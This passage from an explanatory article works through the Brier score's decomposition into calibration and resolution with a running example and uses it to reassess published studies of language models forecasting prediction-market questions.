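On the example's questions, a forecaster that assigns 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't would have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Its resolution would be 0.210, the best possible, because each of its two groups contains only one kind of outcome. Its reliability would be 1, so the decomposition gives 1 − 0.210 + 0.210 = 1.

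Yates describes a stock analyst who gives the probability, in tenths, that the Dow Jones average will rise. The analyst happens to use even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) whenever the index goes on to rise and odd tenths whenever it doesn't. This analyst also has perfect resolution. That is right in a sense, because a reader who knew the code could predict every movement of the index, but anyone who took the probabilities at face value would be badly misled.

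A single terrible forecast can raise a forecaster's measured resolution. Suppose again that the category forecaster gives one head of government a 0.1% instead of a 10% chance of losing office, and that leader then loses office. The question now forms its own group with an outcome rate of 100%. Because that is far from the base rate, resolution rises from 0.040 to 0.048. Reliability rises slightly more, from 0 to 0.010, so the Brier score still gets worse.

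Yates proposed a decomposition that takes account of direction and doesn't need groups:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average forecast − b)² + variance of the forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The covariance equals b(1 − b) times the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. It is positive if the forecaster tends to give higher probabilities to events that happen, and it is −0.210 for the forecaster that is always wrong. Yates considered it central to forecasting skill.

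In the example, though, the covariance favours the category forecaster, 0.040 to 0.030. The category forecaster's forecasts averaged 0.433 for events that happened and 0.243 for those that didn't. The situation forecaster's averages were 0.525 and 0.382, which are closer together because its forecasts were so cautious. Covariance depends on how widely the forecasts are spread, so the caution that increases the reliability term in Murphy's version also lowers the covariance. Dividing by the standard deviations removes this effect and gives correlations of 0.44 for the category forecaster and 0.64 for the situation forecaster. After recalibration, the situation forecaster's covariance is 0.085, which equals its resolution, as it does for any calibrated forecaster.

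*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) reorganises Yates's terms so that none can be negative. One term measures the difference between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes. It accounts for 0.126 of the situation forecaster's Brier score of 0.176, and 0.067 of the category forecaster's 0.170.

### The area under the ROC curve

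Machine-learning researchers more often measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Among all pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, this area is the share in which the event that happened had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) explains this measure and several related ones.

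The example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The category forecaster ranks 1,125 of them correctly and ties on 850, so its area is (1,125 + 850 / 2) / 2,100 = 0.738. The situation forecaster ranks 1,525 correctly and ties on 425, so its area is 0.827. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5. A forecaster that is always wrong gets 0, so the ROC area, unlike resolution, reflects direction.

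The ROC area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the situation forecaster's caution doesn't lower its area, and recalibration doesn't change it. In this respect, the area resembles resolution, but the two measures can rank forecasters' discrimination differently. Suppose a fourth forecaster can pick out ten questions that are certain to resolve yes but can't tell the other 90 apart. Its resolution is 0.054, higher than the category forecaster's 0.040, but its ROC area is only 0.667 because it ties on two thirds of the pairs.

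Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, argue that resolution is the better guide in such cases. They build on a criticism of the ROC area by the statistician David Hand. He showed that using it amounts to averaging the loss from wrong decisions over many possible users, with weights that depend on the forecaster's own forecasts, so two forecasters are held to different standards. The Brier score uses the same weights on users' thresholds for every forecaster. Delong and Wüthrich extended the argument to forecasts of quantities and to the Gini score, a measure used by insurers that is closely related to the ROC area.

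Even so, resolution is a summary, so two forecasters with the same resolution may suit different users. The fourth forecaster would be more useful to someone who acts only when an event is nearly certain, and the category forecaster to someone who wants to know which questions to ignore.

### Too many bins find resolution in noise

The example was easy to decompose because each forecaster used at most three different probabilities. A language model might output 0.37, 0.372 and 0.41, and never repeat a probability. Each question would then form its own group, with an outcome rate of either 0 or 1. Resolution would equal uncertainty, its maximum, and reliability would equal the Brier score. This would happen regardless of the forecaster's skill, so the decomposition would reveal nothing about the forecaster beyond the Brier score.

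The usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as a group. Using only a few bins hides real differences between forecasts. If the situation forecaster's forecasts go into two bins, below and above one half, the unpromising negotiations share a bin with the B questions. Measured resolution falls from 0.085 to 0.083, and the three terms add up to 0.1775 instead of 0.17625.

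Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, traced this discrepancy to differences between forecasts in the same bin and to any relationship between those differences and the outcomes. In their 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific, the three usual terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins. They recommended adding the missing amount to resolution, since recalibration can't easily remove it. Siegert's subtraction puts it into reliability instead.

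Using many bins can cause the opposite problem and inflate the measured resolution. A forecaster who answers twenty questions about fair coin flips with random numbers has a true resolution of zero. If we sort these forecasts into ten bins of two, the two coins in a bin will agree half the time, and that bin will then have an outcome rate of 0 or 1 and appear to show excellent discrimination. The table gives the average measured resolution for different numbers of equally filled bins.

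| Number of bins | Questions per bin | Average measured resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.238 |

With ten bins, a forecaster with no information appears to have more resolution than the situation forecaster. For N coin flips and K bins, noise produces an average resolution of (K − 1)/(4N), so ten bins would still produce 0.023 from 100 questions and 0.005 from 500. With ten bins and 20 questions, noise adds 0.125 to reliability and 0.1125 to resolution, and lowers uncertainty by 0.0125. These errors cancel, so they don't show up in the Brier score.

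Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, describe how the standard method generally overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty, and can misestimate resolution in either direction. Measured resolution is usually too high for forecasters with little discrimination, as with the coin flips. It is too low for a forecaster that separates events perfectly, because it then equals measured uncertainty, which is also too low.

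Ferro and Fricker proposed a decomposition with smaller biases and proved that no decomposition can remove them completely. Such a correction relies on chance moving the outcome rate, r, of a bin with n questions by a predictable amount. One can estimate the resulting squared error as r(1 − r)/(n − 1) and subtract its average from both reliability and resolution. For the ten bins of coin flips, this subtracts 0.125 on average. An adjustment for chance in the overall base rate adds back 0.0125, which leaves an average resolution of zero. One cannot estimate this error for a bin with one question, because n − 1 is zero.

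### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how arbitrary the choice of bins can be. They plotted outcome rates against forecast probabilities for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, the capital of Niger. The plots looked very different with nine, ten and eleven equally wide bins.

Their alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the outcome rate never falls as the forecast rises. The procedure sorts the questions by forecast and pools neighbours whenever this assumption fails. For example, suppose five questions have forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The question at 0.3 resolved yes and the one at 0.4 resolved no, so they form a pool with a rate of one half. The question at 0.6 resolved no, which is below one half, so it joins the pool and lowers the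 rate to one third. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1. Subtracting scores as Siegert does then gives the three terms.

The method doesn't require choosing a number of bins, and no other recalibration that preserves the order of the forecasts gets a better score on the same data under any proper scoring rule. When outcome rates already rise with the forecasts, as they do for all three forecasters in the example, the results match Murphy's. Unlike Murphy's decomposition, the method gives no credit for being consistently wrong. If a forecaster always says the opposite of what happens, the method pools all the questions into one group, and discrimination is zero.

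Isotonic regression doesn't remove the effect of chance. On the twenty coin flips, it would still give an average resolution of about 0.032, though this is much less than the 0.113 from ten bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to their plots that show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results would vary by chance.

They applied the method to four sets of forecasts for Niamey, where uncertainty was 0.244.

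| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model based on data alone | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of a leading physical weather model, is in much the same position as the situation forecaster. It distinguishes wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies do, but its Brier score is worse than theirs and even worse than the base rate's. Perfect recalibration would lower its score from 0.266 to 0.200. The statistically corrected version reached only 0.232, because it was better calibrated than the original but discriminated less well. The 0.200 figure relies on a correction fitted to the same 86 days, so a forecaster could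 not count on reaching it on new days.

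## Does resolution show insight into cases or only knowledge of categories?

The category forecaster has a resolution of 0.040, although it gives all fifty negotiations one probability and all fifty heads of government another. Its forecasts use only the fact that negotiations succeed more often than leaders lose office. A positive resolution therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which negotiations are more likely to succeed.

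*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) defines resolution as the information content of the forecasts, so knowledge of categories counts in full. That is reasonable, because anyone who had only the overall base rate would learn something from a forecaster who knew only the categories. But testing whether a model understands political situations requires measuring how much resolution remains once the categories are known.

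### Resolution between kinds and within kinds

Resolution is the variance of the groups' outcome rates, so by the law of total variance it equals the variance between categories plus the average variance within them. Write bⱼ for the base rate of category j and wⱼ for its share of the questions. If each group of equal forecasts contains questions from only one category, then

Σ wₖ (rₖ − b)² = Σ wⱼ (bⱼ − b)² + Σ wₖ (rₖ − bⱼ)²

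In the last sum, bⱼ is the base rate of the category that group k belongs to. The formula comes from writing rₖ − b as (rₖ − bⱼ) + (bⱼ − b) and squaring it. The cross terms cancel because the group rates within a category average to bⱼ.

The situation forecaster's resolution of 0.085 splits as follows:

Between kinds = 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.040

Within kinds = 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.50)² + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.50)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.10)² = 0.045

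The category forecaster has the same resolution of 0.040 between kinds of question, but none within them. The difference between the two forecasters comes entirely from the fifty negotiations. The situation forecaster doesn't distinguish between individual cases in the questions about heads of government either.

Uncertainty splits in the same way. Of the total of 0.210, 0.040 comes from differences between the kinds and 0.170 is the average uncertainty within them. The situation forecaster resolves 40% of the total uncertainty, and the category forecaster resolves 19%. Within kinds, the situation forecaster resolves 26% of the uncertainty and the category forecaster resolves none.

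The formula fails if a forecaster uses the same probability for questions of different kinds. Suppose the situation forecaster had said 0.40 on the B questions, as it does on the unpromising negotiations. Murphy's method would put all 75 questions into one group, and total resolution would fall to 0.083. Calculating resolution separately for each kind and then averaging still gives 0.045, so it is safer.

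The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness as total resolution. The category forecaster's area is 0.738 over all hundred questions but exactly 0.5 within each kind, because it gives every question of that kind the same probability. The situation forecaster's area is 0.827 overall, 0.80 among the negotiations and 0.5 among the heads of government.

### Apparent skill on two islands

Weather forecasters often combine forecasts from many places and dates into a single score. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) showed that this can make forecasts appear skilful when they are not. It imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's climate.

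On the first island, daily maximum temperatures vary randomly, following a bell curve with mean α and standard deviation 1. On the second island, the mean is −α. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and, for each day, drew 100 forecast temperatures at random from the island's own climate. The forecast probability was the share of these above zero. The draws were unrelated to that day's weather, so a sensible measure should show no skill.

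When α was zero, the measures correctly showed no skill. As α increased, the Brier skill score and a skill score based on the ROC area both rose. If α is 1, for example, the event happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. Forecasting these two frequencies gives a Brier score of 0.13. Always forecasting the combined base rate of 50% gives 0.25, so the skill score is 0.47. If α is 2, the skill score is 0.91. These forecasts are calibrated, and all their apparent skill is resolution between the islands. Their skill score is zero when they are compared with each island's own base rate.

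Genuinely skilful forecasts would get a similar boost. Hamill and Juras point out that this makes good and mediocre forecasters harder to tell apart, because they all look almost perfect when α is very large.

In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras showed that pooling also gives some places more weight than others. The event was now a temperature above 2, and both islands had a mean temperature of zero. Forecasts for the first island were again worthless, while those for the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperatures. They then made temperatures on the second island more variable, which made the event more common there. They used the equitable threat score, a measure for plain yes/no forecasts that is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for random ones. The second island's own score rose from 0.42 to 0.53, but the combined score rose from 0.19 to 0.50 because the island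 with the more uncertain event now dominated it.

They also found a large effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, made for locations across the United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. Pooling all locations gave a threat score of about 0.415. Sorting the locations into six classes by how often such rain fell, then averaging the scores of the classes, gave about 0.28. Here, rainy regions had both better forecasts and more weight, so the second effect probably explains much of the difference.

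Hamill and Juras recommend checking any measure by scoring pure climate forecasts to see whether they get the expected zero. The equivalent for an AI benchmark would be to enter a category forecaster.

Without such a check, published resolution figures are hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested language models on questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. They report that Anthropic's Claude Opus had a resolution of 0.034 on questions that resolved after June 2025, for which uncertainty was 0.215. A category forecaster would achieve the same resolution, with the same uncertainty, on an equal mix of two kinds of question with yes rates of 13% and 50%. The reported figure combines all nine subject areas, so it doesn't show whether Opus did anything like this. Li and colleagues compared the models with a single base rate for all the questions,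 which they describe as a forecast that ignores every question's content, so a model may be able to beat it just by recognising what kind of question it is answering.

### When "yes" is an arbitrary label

Pooling different kinds of question causes another problem, because which outcome counts as yes depends on the wording. "Will the parties sign by the end of the quarter?" could equally be "Will the quarter end without a signature?" This hardly matters for rain forecasts, since every question has the same form. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a mixed collection, the base rate of yes may be no more meaningful than the base rate of "alternative A", the answer that happens to be listed first for each question.

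Suppose we reword half the questions in each group of the running example so that yes becomes no, choosing the halves so that they have the same outcome rate before the rewording. (This needs 200 questions for the counts to be whole numbers.) Each forecaster replaces its probability f with 1 − f on the reworded questions. The category forecaster now says 0.90 when asked whether a head of government will stay in office. Its squared error on each question doesn't change, so its Brier score is still 0.170. But the overall base rate is now 50%, which raises uncertainty from 0.210 to 0.250.

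| Forecaster | Resolution, original wording | Resolution, half reworded | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Category | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Situation | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.176 |

All three forecasters gain 0.040 in resolution with no new information. The constant forecaster now appears to discriminate, because it assigns 0.30 to questions about change and 0.70 to questions about things staying the same. The category forecaster's ROC area also rises, from 0.738 to 0.800.

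The gap in resolution between the category and situation forecasters is still 0.045 because rewording left every forecaster's reliability unchanged, which won't always happen. Suppose a forecaster says 0.40 for events that happen 20% of the time and, equally often, 0.60 for events that happen 40% of the time. Its probabilities are always 0.20 too high, so its reliability is 0.040. After we reword half the questions, half of those with a forecast of 0.40 are original questions, of which 20% resolve yes, and half are reworded ones, of which 60% do. Together, 40% resolve yes. Likewise, 60% of the questions with a forecast of 0.60 resolve yes, so the forecaster now appears perfectly calibrated despite its large bias toward yes. Its resolution stays at 0.010 while the other forecasters' rises.

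In an extreme case, someone who already knew the answers could word every question so that it resolved yes. Uncertainty and resolution would both be zero for every forecaster, so the Brier score would consist entirely of calibration error.

Resolution within a category is less sensitive to wording. If we reword every question in the category to swap yes and no, its base rate changes from bⱼ to 1 − bⱼ and all the distances from it stay the same. Resolution between categories can change, however. Two equally large categories with yes rates of 20% and 10% contribute 0.0025, but if we reword all the questions in the second, its rate becomes 90% and their contribution rises to 0.1225. Mixed wording inside a category does distort resolution within it, so even the category forecaster in the reworded example seems to distinguish between heads of government.

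### Two remedies and a test on four systems

One remedy that Merkle and Hartman discuss is to word every question so that yes means a change from the status quo. The running example follows this rule. Under it, the overall base rate is the share of cases in which something changed, and a forecaster gets no resolution for knowing that change is rare. But the rule doesn't cover every question. If the answers are ranges for a stock index, for example, none is obviously the status quo.

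Their more general remedy is to shuffle each question's possible answers at random, calculate the decomposition, repeat this many times and average the results. Shuffling doesn't change the Brier score, and the labels are the same for all forecasters. They tested this method, without status-quo wording, on four systems from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Each system had made daily forecasts on 76 questions, for a total of 8,968 forecasts. The tournament summed the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores for yes/no questions were twice the Brier scores used here.

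| System | Total score | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.442 |

System 1 had the best discrimination but the worst total score, and System 2 had the best total score. Like the situation forecaster, System 1 had low covariance and separated the outcomes well by Murphy's measure, but its poor calibration hurt its score more than its discrimination helped.

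But its lead in discrimination was only 0.010, and the 8,968 forecasts share just 76 outcomes, so chance could easily account for it. Merkle and Hartman give a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050 for the difference in discrimination between Systems 2 and 3. That interval covers only the variation between random shuffles, not how the result might have differed with other questions.

The averaged terms also lose some of their ordinary meaning. In a set of questions about military conflict, calibration concerns how often conflict breaks out. After shuffling, it concerns whichever answers happened to be drawn, and discrimination no longer means telling conflict from peace. A general tendency to overestimate conflict can cancel out, as it did for the biased forecaster above. Merkle and Hartman themselves call the new base rate "artificial". With only yes/no questions, it tends toward 50% regardless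 of how often the events happen.

The size of the discrimination term in their test is also artificial. About 70% of the questions had two possible answers and others had up to five, so Merkle and Hartman added dummy answers, each with a forecast and an outcome of zero, to bring every question up to five. Uncertainty came to 0.769, close to the 0.8 for five equally likely answers. If the dummies are shuffled among the real answers, a forecaster that gives 50% to each answer on every yes/no question gets a discrimination of about 0.30 just for giving the dummies no chance. The four systems can still be compared because they all had the same dummies. But a discrimination of 0.6 out of a possible 0.8 is little evidence of how well a system could tell one political situation from another.

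### Scoring within categories

Shuffling does not remove the credit for knowing categories. To remove it, one has to calculate results separately for questions with similar base rates, as Hamill and Juras did.

Whether a forecaster appears to have insight into individual cases depends on the measure used. In the example, forecasting each kind's base rate gives an average Brier score of 0.170. The situation forecaster's 0.176 gives it a skill score of −0.04 relative to those base rates, which suggests that its forecasts add nothing to knowledge of the categories. Calculating a skill score for each kind and averaging the two, as Hamill and Juras also propose, gives −0.25, because the forecaster scores 0.20 on the negotiations but −0.69 on the heads of government, where it was badly calibrated. Only within-kind resolution, 0.045, shows that it can distinguish between negotiations.

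Someone also has to choose the categories, and subject areas may be a poor choice. Both kinds of question in the example would probably be labelled "politics", so scoring within politics would leave the category forecaster with its full resolution of 0.040. Hamill and Juras could sort locations by how often heavy rain fell because they had 25 years of records. For many political questions, no such records exist, and people may disagree about which past cases are comparable.

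Categories can contain very few questions. Of Li and colleagues' 1,502 questions that resolved after June 2025, 745 were in a leftover category called "other", 64 were in politics and 34 were in geopolitics. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on the geopolitics questions, its best among categories with at least 20 questions. The later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same questions, its worst. A little over four completely wrong forecasts would account for the gap, so it is weak evidence that the newer model understands geopolitics less well.

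Small categories inflate resolution even more. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calculates Murphy's terms by sorting all 350 of an agent's predictions into ten bins. If the questions were coin flips and the forecasts random, this would produce an average resolution of about 0.006. Dividing the predictions into ten categories of 35, each with its own ten bins, would raise the average to 0.064, which is more than the situation forecaster's genuine 0.045. A correction for chance would help on average, but estimates from so few questions would still be imprecise.

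The reference forecast can also cause the opposite error. A category base rate calculated from the questions being scored partly reflects luck that no forecaster could have known about. With two coin flips in a category, a base rate calculated afterwards has an average Brier score of 0.125, while a forecaster who correctly says 50% gets 0.25. Hamill and Juras warn that this can make real skill look smaller than it is, and they recommend using separate data for the base rates where possible.

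### Ever finer categories

Even with unlimited data, a scorer would have to decide how finely to divide questions into categories. Suppose a researcher studies past negotiations and finds that talks with a mediator and a published draft succeed 80% of the time, while others succeed 20% of the time. If these are the promising and unpromising negotiations of the example, a scorer could treat them as separate categories. The situation forecaster's 0.045 would then count as resolution between categories, leaving zero within them, even though its forecasts hadn't changed. After the study, anyone could use a table with three rows to produce the same forecasts that had looked like insight into particular cases.

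Philosophers call the problem of choosing among the many groups an event belongs to the reference class problem, which Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. A scorer can't solve it by taking the narrowest class, because every negotiation is unique if described in enough detail. Each would end up in its own category, with an outcome rate of 0 or 1. No uncertainty would remain within categories, so even a forecaster that predicted every outcome correctly would have a within-category resolution of zero.

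Positive within-category resolution can show at most that a forecaster knows more about the questions than a particular list of categories captures. This is a weak test if the categories are broad subject areas, but it can be demanding if the list is good and the scorer fixes it before seeing any forecasts.

A scorer can make the choice of questions less arbitrary by selecting those on which two forecasters disagree. In the example, the situation forecaster gives a lower probability than the category forecaster on 25 questions. The category forecaster says 0.50 on these, the situation forecaster says 0.40, and only five resolve yes. If each question had an independent 50% chance of resolving yes, five or fewer would do so only about once in 500 times. The category forecaster is clearly missing something, and this test doesn't require a definition of "unpromising". On the other 75 questions,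 the category forecaster averages 0.23 and the situation forecaster 0.43, while a third resolve yes, so both are off by 0.10. The comparison shows that the situation forecaster has information missing from the category forecaster's table, but this could come from an understanding of the parties or from a longer table.

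## Are AI forecasters short of calibration or of resolution?

In the running example, the situation forecaster came second because of poor calibration, and a table of corrections would have put it first. For the few language models with usable Murphy terms, correcting the probabilities would improve Brier scores only slightly, because most of each score comes from uncertainty that the models don't resolve. Some of that uncertainty is chance, which no forecaster could remove, so low resolution doesn't by itself show how much a model has missed.

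### Claude without search

Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. They gave six models only the wording of each question, without news, search results or prices. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved from 30 June 2025 onward. On the later half, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 0.024 to 0.033 better than always forecasting the base rate. Two older and smaller Alibaba models, Qwen2.5 32B and 7B, scored 0.210 and 0.234.

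Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes, which gave it an advantage of 0.034 over always forecasting 50%. The best Claude model beat the base rate by about the same amount.

Li and colleagues publish Murphy terms only for "Opus" and don't say which version. Its total score of 0.193 is closest to that of Opus 4.6. On the later questions, its reliability was 0.012, its resolution was 0.034 and the uncertainty was 0.215, so perfect recalibration would lower its score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Opus resolved 16% of the uncertainty, slightly less than the 19% that the category forecaster resolves in the example.

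Recalibrating the four Claude models could still change their order completely, because their scores lie within 0.009 of each other, which is less than the calibration error of Opus alone. Their current order is therefore poor evidence about which model has the best resolution.

Opus had higher resolution (0.048) but worse reliability (0.023) on the earlier questions, whose answers may have been in its training data. Remembered outcomes could explain the higher resolution. However, the two periods have different questions, and their 95% intervals overlap for both resolution and reliability.

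Some of the later questions weren't new to the models either. Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, and 488 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had resolved before then. For Opus 4.6, the figure is 51 of 1,501.

Li and colleagues give only total scores for the other models. Qwen 7B scored 0.018 worse than the base rate, so its calibration error must have exceeded its resolution by that amount. The 32B model scored 0.006 better than the base rate, so its resolution must have slightly exceeded its calibration error. We can't tell from these totals whether the larger model had lower calibration error, higher resolution, or both.

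Li and colleagues also had no stronger forecaster for comparison, since they didn't record the market's prices or test systems that can search for news. Their results therefore don't show how much of the remaining 0.181 a better-informed forecaster could have removed.

### A confidence figure with two meanings

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, judged calibration much more harshly. He tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved yes. Each model received a question and its resolution rules, and Nel mentions no access to search. He concluded that all five models were overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.241.

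But several of the models may have reported their confidence in whichever answer they gave, instead of their confidence that the answer was yes. Nel's prompt required a yes or no answer, then a number from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence that the answer was yes. A model that is 90% sure of a no should write 10. According to the same prompt, though, a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which could suggest writing 90 instead.

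The published counts suggest that this happened often. In the table, "confidence" is the average probability given to whichever outcome was forecast as more likely, so a forecast of 10% counts as 90% confidence in a no.

| Model | Answered yes | Gave 50% or more | Confidence | Answers correct | Published Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 74% | 69% | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 74% | 64% | 0.339 |
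| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 82% | 66% | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 79% | 67% | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 80% | 65% | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered no on 231 questions and gave a number of 50 or more on at least 230 of them. It was probably reporting its confidence in its own answer. If so, the published Brier score counts a confident, correct no as a confident mistake, and the scores of 0.339 and above are a poor measure of forecasting ability.

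The models were still overconfident if we read the numbers as their confidence in the answers they gave. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than its confidence, and it was wrong 28% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. Nel found that the models with extended reasoning were the worst calibrated. On this reading, they are still more overconfident than the other two, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out from Qwen and Kimi.

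Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instructions, so its forecasts can be decomposed. Nel gives the average forecast and the share of yes outcomes for ten bins, which imply a reliability of 0.020, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.241. Correcting for chance lowers reliability to about 0.013 and resolution to about 0.027. These are close to the figures Li and colleagues found for Opus on Polymarket questions, and again the model resolved only about a seventh of the uncertainty.

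Nel's bins also show that Opus 4.5's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave an average of 5% happened 19% of the time, and those it gave an average of 95% happened 70% of the time.

### More resolution, but perhaps from the price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report much higher resolution in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in five arrangements on the same 100 Polymarket questions, which resolved between October 2025 and April 2026. In one, three copies answered separately and the system averaged their forecasts. In another, a "researcher", an "analyst" and a "forecaster" worked in sequence, and in a third, the copies revised their forecasts until they roughly agreed. The table compares the best and worst of the five with the earlier results.

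| Forecaster | Questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, later questions (Li and colleagues) | about 1,500 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 16% |
| Opus 4.5 (Nel) | 300 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 14% |
| Opus 4.6, in sequence (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) | 100 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.249 | 44% |
| Opus 4.6, until agreement (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) | 100 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.249 | 38% |

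Web search was off in this experiment, but every copy could look up the market's recent prices. Access to these prices is the most obvious explanation for why resolution was about three times as high with a similar model. A forecaster that copied an informative price would have high resolution without knowing anything else about the event. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of questions and from chance, which inflates resolution when 100 forecasts are split into ten bins.

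Chance also affects the reliability figures. With 100 questions spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with this much resolution would have a reliability of about 0.015, so the observed values of 0.013 to 0.026 are weak evidence of any calibration error.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested whether the arrangement affects calibration error and resolution differently. They predicted in advance that requiring copies to agree would reduce resolution, because agreement suppresses differences of opinion. That arrangement did have the lowest resolution, but it also had the highest calibration error. Its Brier score was 0.028 worse than that of the sequence, and slightly more than half of the gap came from resolution. They warn that 100 questions are too few for exact comparisons of the two terms, and none of the differences in Brier score was significant after they corrected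 for multiple comparisons.

The same two researchers list Murphy terms for five more models in *Foresight Arena*, under names such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2". These figures come from a simulation, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about any AI system. According to a note in the paper, the names are placeholders for models yet to be tested. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov nevertheless cite the simulated behaviour of two of these models as an empirical observation in their later paper.

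### Hedging or overconfidence?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report the opposite of the overconfidence in Nel's data. In *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, they write that language models are too cautious, giving perhaps 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, or 95% when the outcome is already certain. They suspect that training on human ratings of the models' answers causes this caution. Nel suggests that the same kind of training is a cause of overconfidence, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Neither study tested its explanation.

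According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and colleagues that looked up news articles approached the calibration of human crowds on questions from five forecasting sites, but this doesn't settle whether AI forecasters are short of calibration or of resolution. Li and colleagues believe that the newer Claude models hedge. The correlation between two Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.75 on the later questions, compared with 0.53 on the earlier ones, which they attribute to a shared tendency to stay near base rates. But models with the same information would also make the same errors, whether or not they hedged.

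Both findings may be right, because the systems differ. Nel examined single answers from models that apparently had no access to news. Alur and colleagues' system averages ten forecasts, each from a run of OpenAI's o3 that does its own news search. Averaging can make the combined forecast too cautious even when no individual forecast is. If several runs each find a different piece of evidence for an event and each give a forecast of 70%, the combined evidence may justify 85%, but the average is still 70%.

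Alur and colleagues found the same pattern in human forecasts. They took the median of about eight superforecasters' forecasts on each question, and moving these medians away from 50% improved them. So underconfidence in combined forecasts is not unique to language models, although Alur and colleagues also give examples of individual runs that hedge.

### How Platt scaling works

Alur and colleagues correct for caution with Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecast after the model has made it. The method works with the log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. For an original forecast f and an adjusted forecast g,

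ln(g/(1 − g)) = a × ln(f/(1 − f)) + c

The coefficient a pushes forecasts away from 50% when it is above 1 and pulls them toward 50% when it is between 0 and 1. The coefficient c moves all forecasts toward yes or toward no. Alur and colleagues leave out c and set a to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work.

The situation forecaster gives a promising negotiation a probability of 0.60. The odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and their logarithm is 0.405. Multiplying the logarithm by 1.73 gives 0.702, which corresponds to odds of 2.02 and a probability of 2.02/3.02, or 0.67. The outcome rate was 0.80, so the adjustment removes about a third of the error. The same adjustment changes 0.40 to 0.33 and the 0.35 for heads of government to 0.25.

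| Forecaster | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reliability before | Reliability after | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.210 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Category | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| Situation | 0.176 | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 0.085 |

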